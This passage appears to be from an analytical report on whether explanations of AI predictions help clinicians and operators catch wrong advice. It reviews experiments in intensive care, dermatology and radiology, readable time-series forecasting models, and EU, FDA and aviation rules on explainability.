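The doctors were nevertheless good at rejecting the unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the decisions of all 38 participating doctors. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They didn't look at the patient's chart or monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they probably recognized the danger from the doses themselves,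 which they could compare with the ones they had just prescribed.

This is encouraging, but the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and the doctors might have missed a subtler error. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in ten were unsafe, a safety check that relied on doctors who behaved this way would stop about 8 unsafe and 26 safe recommendations out of every 100.

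### Who notices a bad explanation

The study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested both lay people and doctors. In the first experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI diagnosis was right for ten and wrong for two. One group saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence. The others also saw a heat map of important regions, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V.

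The table shows how far each type of help changed accuracy, in percentage points:

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People who saw explanations followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect. When the AI was right, they persuaded people more than heat maps or similar images did, especially if dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. People evidently weren't judging the explanations by their medical quality.

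The overall gain depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the diagnosis alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of right diagnoses, the explanation helps overall only when

$$4.8\,p>6.5\,(1-p)$$

So the AI has to be right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment it was right 83% of the time, but many systems that warn of patient deterioration produce mostly false alerts. If 12% of a system's warnings were right, as in the test of a commercial sepsis model described earlier, the same effects would lower accuracy by about 5 points. People would probably learn to distrust such a system, so the real loss might be smaller. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, one of the researchers told Zewe that the lay users improved mainly because the AI models were very good.

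In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph from many possibilities. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the diagnosis with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published study.

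Wrong AI diagnoses barely affected the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. It also would not change if a doctor replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for the role of expertise, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more.

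The written explanations did help the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. Doctors who can better judge when to be unsure might ask for a second opinion when they need one, even if their first diagnosis is no better.

### Changing the decision

A 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues measured how explanations affect what doctors prescribe. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 sepsis cases on a computer, choosing doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the most important inputs.

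The AI recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by 90 ml an hour from the dose chosen by doctors who saw no advice for the same patients. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. For the other drug, the shift was the same with or without the explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained advice any more closely than doctors who didn't.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may have persuaded the doctors as much as anything could, or that a list of inputs was too simple an explanation to add anything. Because the experiment had no agreed correct dose, its averages can't show whether the explanations made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less.

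Recording advice only as accepted or rejected can miss partial acceptance. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians used a system that recommended sepsis treatments and explained them. The paper reports that explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI, but that they often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. For example, a doctor might give the recommended drug but wait an hour before giving more fluid. A measure of agreement would count this as a partial failure, although it could be the best treatment.

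People can also correct poor advice without a detailed account of the model's reasoning. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better than the original treatment decisions overall, but much weaker in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care doctors six of these complex decisions to make.

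Doctors who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, while always following the advice would have been right only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who received a less prescriptive form of advice were right 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment. If so, a clear recommendation can be useful even when it is wrong, as long as the user knows enough to question it. But comparing the doctors with someone who always follows the advice doesn't show how much better they did than they would have without it.

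### Why acceptance isn't accuracy

Some experiments find that explanations make users accept more advice, but this doesn't show that users reject wrong advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 doctors who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's recommendation in one of three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

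Acceptance was highest when doctors also saw the clinical interpretation. Among senior doctors, the average weight on advice was 0.34 for the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP values and 0.73 with both SHAP values and the clinical interpretation. Trust, satisfaction and ease of use rose too. This would help a hospital that has an accurate system but can't get its staff to use it.

But suppose a patient needs 2 units of blood, the surgeon plans to order 2, and the system wrongly recommends 6. The surgeon would order about 3.4 units with a weight of 0.34 and about 4.9 with a weight of 0.73. The more acceptable explanation therefore moves the order further from what the patient needs. If the patient needed 6 units, the same explanation would improve the decision, but the acceptance score would be the same in both cases.

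Accuracy can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice if all the advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice in its experiment was always correct. Anything that persuaded participants to agree with the advice would have raised their accuracy, even a bad explanation or a more confident tone.

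*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated three types of explanation. Counterfactuals scored higher than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings suggest that people will like counterfactuals, but they don't show whether counterfactuals help people catch more errors.

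### Experiments with known errors

The most direct test is to show people right and wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and compare their decisions with the correct answers. Most of these experiments use medical images for which a correct diagnosis is available. Heat maps on an X-ray differ from attributions for sensor readings, so the results only partly apply to sensor forecasts.

In a randomized experiment across 13 American states, 457 hospital clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from one that was deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

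| | Prediction alone | Prediction with an image-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they saw the biased model's predictions. The effect could range from a further loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, but even a gain of 7 would leave clinicians worse off than if they had never seen the predictions.

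The same review describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of important regions. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to it because the neurosurgeons saw the map last.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more favorable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Their 2026 experiment gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists had no AI help, while others received one of three types of advice from GPT-4: a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those given step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and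 7.2 points more often than those given the brief diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors. Their figures for how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis don't clearly support this:

| Type of advice | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
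| Brief diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw the step-by-step reasoning or the brief version. The reasoning seems to protect against errors only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, which led most radiologists to repeat GPT-4's mistake. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning also accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound, so they weren't reacting much to its quality.

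Part of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a brief diagnosis. The improvement remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It wasn't significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three types of advice were equally right or wrong, but there were fewer of these cases. The figures for wrong diagnoses are also rough, because each type of advice was wrong in only a handful of the 20 cases.

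These experiments used GPT-4 models from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so following them would help users more overall, but it wouldn't necessarily be easier to recognize the remaining mistakes, which may come with more fluent and convincing explanations.

### Deciding before seeing the forecast

If people have trouble judging explanations, they could instead make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues compared users who made their own diagnosis first with users who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. Among primary care doctors given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. However, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy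 once both groups had reviewed their decisions.

Having people form their own judgment first is harder with sensor forecasts, because an alarm usually arrives when nobody is thinking about that pump or patient. A hospital could still show the alert first and withhold the explanation until the nurse has examined the patient and recorded a likely cause. A plant could do the same with an operator checking a pump. The delay would be acceptable for a bearing that may fail next week, but not for a patient whose oxygen may fall within five minutes.

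The experiments described here all involve medical decisions, and plant operators may respond differently because they can often check a suspect reading against a second instrument. A plant could test this by replaying old alarms, including known false ones, to three groups of operators. One group would see only the alarm, another would also see the explanation, and the third would see the explanation only after writing down a diagnosis. The plant could then compare how many faults each group found and how many healthy machines it would have stopped.

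## Should explanations be required?

If explanations seldom help people catch wrong forecasts, requiring one with every alarm could add work without making anyone safer. Researchers disagree about what regulators and buyers should ask for instead. Most of the debate concerns medicine, but many of the arguments apply equally to industrial equipment.

### Testing the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, caution against making explainability a requirement for models in clinical use. They argue as follows:

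1. People want explanations because they hope to gain trust, see how a model reaches its output and reduce bias.
2. Current methods are unlikely to achieve this for decisions about individual patients.
3. Rigorous testing, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, is a more direct way to reach the same goals.

Later research gives little reason to reject the second premise. A 2026 review of AI for kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found that none of the studies using SHAP, LIME or similar methods had fully validated their explanations with clinicians. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns that a rule requiring explanations of black-box models would, for now, mean requiring post-hoc methods.

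The case of the Epic sepsis model supports the third premise. Kamran and colleagues found the model's weakness by comparing its accuracy before and after doctors' first orders, without explaining any alerts. But to design that test, they had to suspect that the orders mattered, and an attribution that ranked antibiotics first would have been a useful hint.

Testing also covers only the conditions that researchers think to include. For example, one neural network for reading X-rays relied partly on the word "portable" in the image, which described the machine, not the patient. A hospital with the same mix of machines could test this network, get good results, and then see its accuracy drop after buying new equipment.

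### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main premise is that making a model readable usually sacrifices little or no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age or a pump's average flow.

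Rudin herself worked on forecasts of electrical grid failures in New York City, using repair tickets, inspections and cable records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from examining the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. The most accurate models used a small number of meaningful inputs.

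Rudin's other main premise is that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, because a perfect explanation would equal the model and make it unnecessary. This argument works against explanations that imitate the whole model, but less well against Shapley values, which can be exact without replacing the model, just as a day's average temperature can be correct without describing every hour. The better objection is that such summaries leave out too much. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps of the same photograph, one explaining why it might show a husky and the other why it might show a flute.

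She suggests two possible rules:

- Nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.
- Organizations that introduce a black box must report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The second proposal is weaker but would settle many arguments. In the comparison of deterioration scores described earlier, the best machine-learning model was more accurate than the hand-calculated score. A readable model trained on the same data might recover much of that extra accuracy, but a hospital can't tell unless someone builds one.

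Readable models can still mislead people about causes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to diagnose kidney disease. It performed well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its SHAP values didn't match the causes that the researchers had built into the simulation:

- Smoking caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but it had the lowest importance because the model already knew who had high blood pressure.
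- Older age increased the risk of kidney disease, but the model treated it as protective. Older people are often in hospital for other reasons, so among hospital patients the relationship was reversed.
- Insulin had no effect on the kidneys, but it ranked first because doctors prescribe it for diabetes, which the model couldn't see.

Carriero and colleagues point out that a fully transparent model would learn the same patterns. Rudin's rules would therefore help people understand what the model computed, but not find the illness or choose a treatment.

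### Readable forecasters put to the test

Rudin's premise about accuracy applies to meaningful inputs, and a window of several thousand raw readings is a harder case. Two recent forecasting models show what readability can mean for such a window.

**IB-Forecast**, from Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, chooses a small share of the readings and bases its forecast on those:

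1. Subtract each channel's average and divide by its standard deviation. Then subtract the usual daily or weekly pattern, which leaves only the deviations.
2. Cut each channel into short pieces, and have a small network score every piece.
3. Keep the pieces that score highly enough and set the deviations in all the others to zero. The user chooses roughly what share to keep.
4. Forecast the future deviations from the pieces that remain, then add back the usual pattern and the channel's level.

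Suppose a pump's temperature averages 60 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and at 14:00 it is usually 62 °C, half a standard deviation above average. Today at 14:00 it reads 66 °C, one standard deviation above the usual reading for that time. If the model drops that difference, it forecasts as if the reading had been 62 °C.

Zheng and colleagues tested IB-Forecast on four electricity transformer datasets and one weather dataset. Its average squared error was 0.344, compared with 0.343 for the best black-box model and 0.358 for the next best readable one. On the three datasets used to test its explanations, it kept 14–20% of the pieces, which raised the squared error by at most 3.5% compared with using all of them.

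They then measured how well each explanation matched its model's forecasts. A score near 1 means that deleting the readings an explanation selects changes the forecast about as much as deleting all the readings, and that keeping only the selected readings barely changes it.

| Model | Explanation | Transformer (hourly) | Transformer (15-minute) | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | Its own | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
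| IB-Forecast | Replacing one piece at a time | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| IB-Forecast | Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| DLinear | Its own | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| PatchDecomp | Its own | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Its own | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |

The last three are existing forecasters that their developers consider readable, and most of their scores are poor. But DLinear multiplies past readings by fixed weights and adds them up, so its explanation is exact. It scores badly on the transformer data because its forecast depends a little on many readings, and the test gives higher scores to models that depend on a few. The negative scores are more worrying, because they mean the readings given the most credit often couldn't reproduce the model's forecast.

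IB-Forecast's own high scores partly follow from its design, since the test deletes readings the same way the model does. Saying that the model needs only 14–20% of the observations is also slightly misleading, because it calculates each channel's average from the whole window and processes every piece before selecting which to keep. If a pump's temperature has been 10 °C too high all day, the average includes that evidence, but the highlighted pieces may not show it.

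*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) explains its forecasts with named conditions, or concepts, such as "cold" or "calm". A language model proposes these concepts once, along with a short program for each to label the training data. The forecasting network then learns to estimate how strongly each concept applies and builds its forecast from those estimates. An optional side channel passes on numerical details that the concepts miss. For a pump, a concept might be "vibration rising while load is steady", which an engineer would find easier to use than a list of the minutes that most influenced the forecast.

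Jiang and colleagues forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing. At one site, the average error was 12.71 micrograms per cubic metre, close to the 12.34 of the best black-box model. However, the version with that accuracy relied heavily on the side channel. The table shows what happened when they penalized its use more strongly:

| Penalty on the side channel | Error of the full model | Error using the concepts alone |
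|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

Readability reduced accuracy in this case, since the version that really works through its concepts has an error about 24% higher than the best black box. These models also received the actual future weather and the future levels of other pollutants. With past data alone, ConceptTS's error was 55.59, though other models did about as badly.

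The forecast depends on the concepts. With the side channel off, replacing the network's concept estimates with the opposite of the true labels raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7. But using the true labels also raised it, to 23.3. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the network's estimates distinguish "very cold" from "slightly cold", which a yes-or-no label can't. The estimates could also carry information unrelated to the concept's name, and an engineer reading "cold: 0.7" couldn't tell whether they did.

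They found a similar problem in ProtoTS, an earlier model that explains a forecast by its similarity to typical curves. On their data, the similarity scores were nearly the same for every input, and most of the useful information reached the forecast without passing through them. A user would have seen a readable explanation that described very little of the calculation.

Neither model has been tested on machine failures or patient deterioration. ConceptTS was worst at learning concepts about shape, such as a steady rise or fall. This matters on a hospital ward, where staff need to catch a slow drift across several vital signs.

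### Explanations as a safeguard

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations, including post-hoc ones, as protection against losing control of AI. They accept that models need rigorous testing but argue that it isn't enough, because a model can rely on accidental patterns, treat some groups unfairly or become unreliable when its input data change. Hospitals can also start using a model very quickly. Clinicians who see the reasons for a forecast can help detect a model's failures.

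They answer seven criticisms, including these:

- **Explanations can be wrong.** Every technology fails sometimes, and users can learn when to expect it.
- **People misuse them.** Researchers misuse p-values too, and nobody concludes that science should abandon significance tests.
- **Users can't judge an explanation of a single case.** This is mostly a problem with images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose is a sensible reason.
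- **Medicine already uses drugs that nobody fully understands.** It also uses X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate.

The reply about single cases is weaker for sensor data than for medical records, because a glucose value has a clear meaning while one vibration reading among thousands, like a pixel in an image, means little on its own. The broader problem is that the safeguard works only if people act on what they see, and in the experiments described earlier, explanations seldom helped them reject bad advice.

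The argument is stronger for developers, who can examine many forecasts at once. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. They report that Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can be useful at this general level.

Cinà and colleagues prefer simple, readable models where possible, and they don't think the field is mature enough for guidelines to require explanation methods. They would let developers choose a method and ask them to justify the choice. Despite their apparent differences, none of the three positions supports a rule that every alert must come with a SHAP chart.

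Another reason to require explanations is accountability after something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that the duty to make a system auditable, explainable and open to challenge should grow with the clinical risk. If a patient dies after a missed alert, the family may want to know why. Investigators could learn a great deal by rerunning the model if the hospital had kept the inputs and the exact version. Requiring hospitals to keep these records might therefore help the family more than requiring an explanatory chart at the bedside.

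### Helping doctors think

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, think the debate starts from the wrong kind of tool. Most systems give the doctor a finished conclusion, and the explanation serves mainly to justify it. Sokol and colleagues would prefer tools that help doctors compare possibilities and change their minds.

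Sokol and colleagues' main example is sepsis in children. Two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, can have identical readings at a given moment, so a model that uses only those readings gives them the same forecast. Sokol and colleagues suggest a tool that projects several possible courses for each patient, such as what might happen if a missing blood test came back positive or negative. The doctor could then choose a plan that works in most of them.

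Some nurses in newborn intensive care recognized dangerous infections before the blood results arrived but couldn't explain how. By studying individual cases, researchers identified the signs the nurses were using and turned them into a training program. Some of these signs were the opposite of those in adults. If hospitals had ignored every warning that came without an explanation, they would have ignored these nurses' warnings.

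Sokol and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Projecting a treatment's effects also requires a model that has learned those effects correctly, which the glucose models described earlier often hadn't. Sokol and colleagues recommend building on readable models, but readability alone wouldn't prevent a model from learning the wrong effects.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organization using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that a person be able to oversee the system, recognize the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

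An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of these duties. The new dates come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*:

| System | When the high-risk duties start | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Safety component of a water or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 | No, it excludes critical infrastructure |
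| Deterioration alert that is a high-risk medical device | 2 August 2028 | Only if it also counts as a listed use, such as triage |
| Safety component built into a machine | Most no longer apply directly; machinery law covers it | No |

The high-risk duties won't apply to many maintenance forecasts. According to Cooley, AI functions that only assist users or optimize performance don't automatically count as high-risk if their failure wouldn't endanger health or safety. A manufacturer that lawfully sells a model before the deadline can also keep selling it without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. A deterioration alert already on the market could therefore remain in use for years without meeting Articles 13 and 14.

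A SHAP chart wouldn't satisfy any of the three articles by itself. Article 13 also requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits, and it requires information that helps explain the output only where applicable. A chart could help a nurse interpret an alert, as Article 14 intends, but if it makes her more likely to accept a false one, it works against the article's purpose. Article 86 concerns the whole decision, so if an alert moved a patient down the queue, the patient is entitled to hear what part the alert played and what else the staff considered, and a chart of vital signs shows neither.

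The law also doesn't specify how accurate an explanation has to be. Rudin pointed out that the EU's earlier data protection rules didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be complete or faithful to the model. Requiring an explanation to be "clear and meaningful" doesn't resolve this, because a false explanation can also be clear.

### US rules on decision-support software

In the United States, the question is whether an explanation can free software from regulation as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals if it meets several conditions. Two of them matter most for sensor forecasts:

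- The software doesn't analyze medical images, or patterns and signals from devices that measure the body.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. Under the guidance, a single laboratory glucose result is ordinary medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A model that forecasts deterioration from a bedside monitor's signals therefore fails the first condition, whatever explanation comes with it.

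A model that uses only a nurse's hourly notes might meet that condition but fail the second. According to the FDA, professionals don't have enough time in time-critical situations to review the basis of a recommendation independently. A warning of cardiac arrest would be an obvious example. Even when there is time, a SHAP chart would rarely be enough, because a proper review also requires knowing how the model works, what data it learned from and how well it performed in tests.

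Software that fails these conditions is still allowed if its developer meets the FDA's requirements for devices, which focus on safety and effectiveness. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2021 were black boxes. In practice, American regulation has been closer to Ghassemi and colleagues' position than to Rudin's.

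### Aviation

The AI Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, which the 2026 regulation also amended, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025.

EASA defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in enough detail and at the right time. The agency distinguishes what developers and accident investigators need from what people need while using the system. An investigator may have weeks to study a recorded flight, but a pilot may have only seconds to take in an explanation.

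A SHAP chart could be part of the evidence for developers and investigators. Before giving one to a maintenance crew, the developer would have to show that it is reliable, which is difficult when the scores change with the baseline or between runs. But EASA's definition concerns how the system produced its result, so a faithful and well-timed chart could meet it without telling the mechanic which part is worn.
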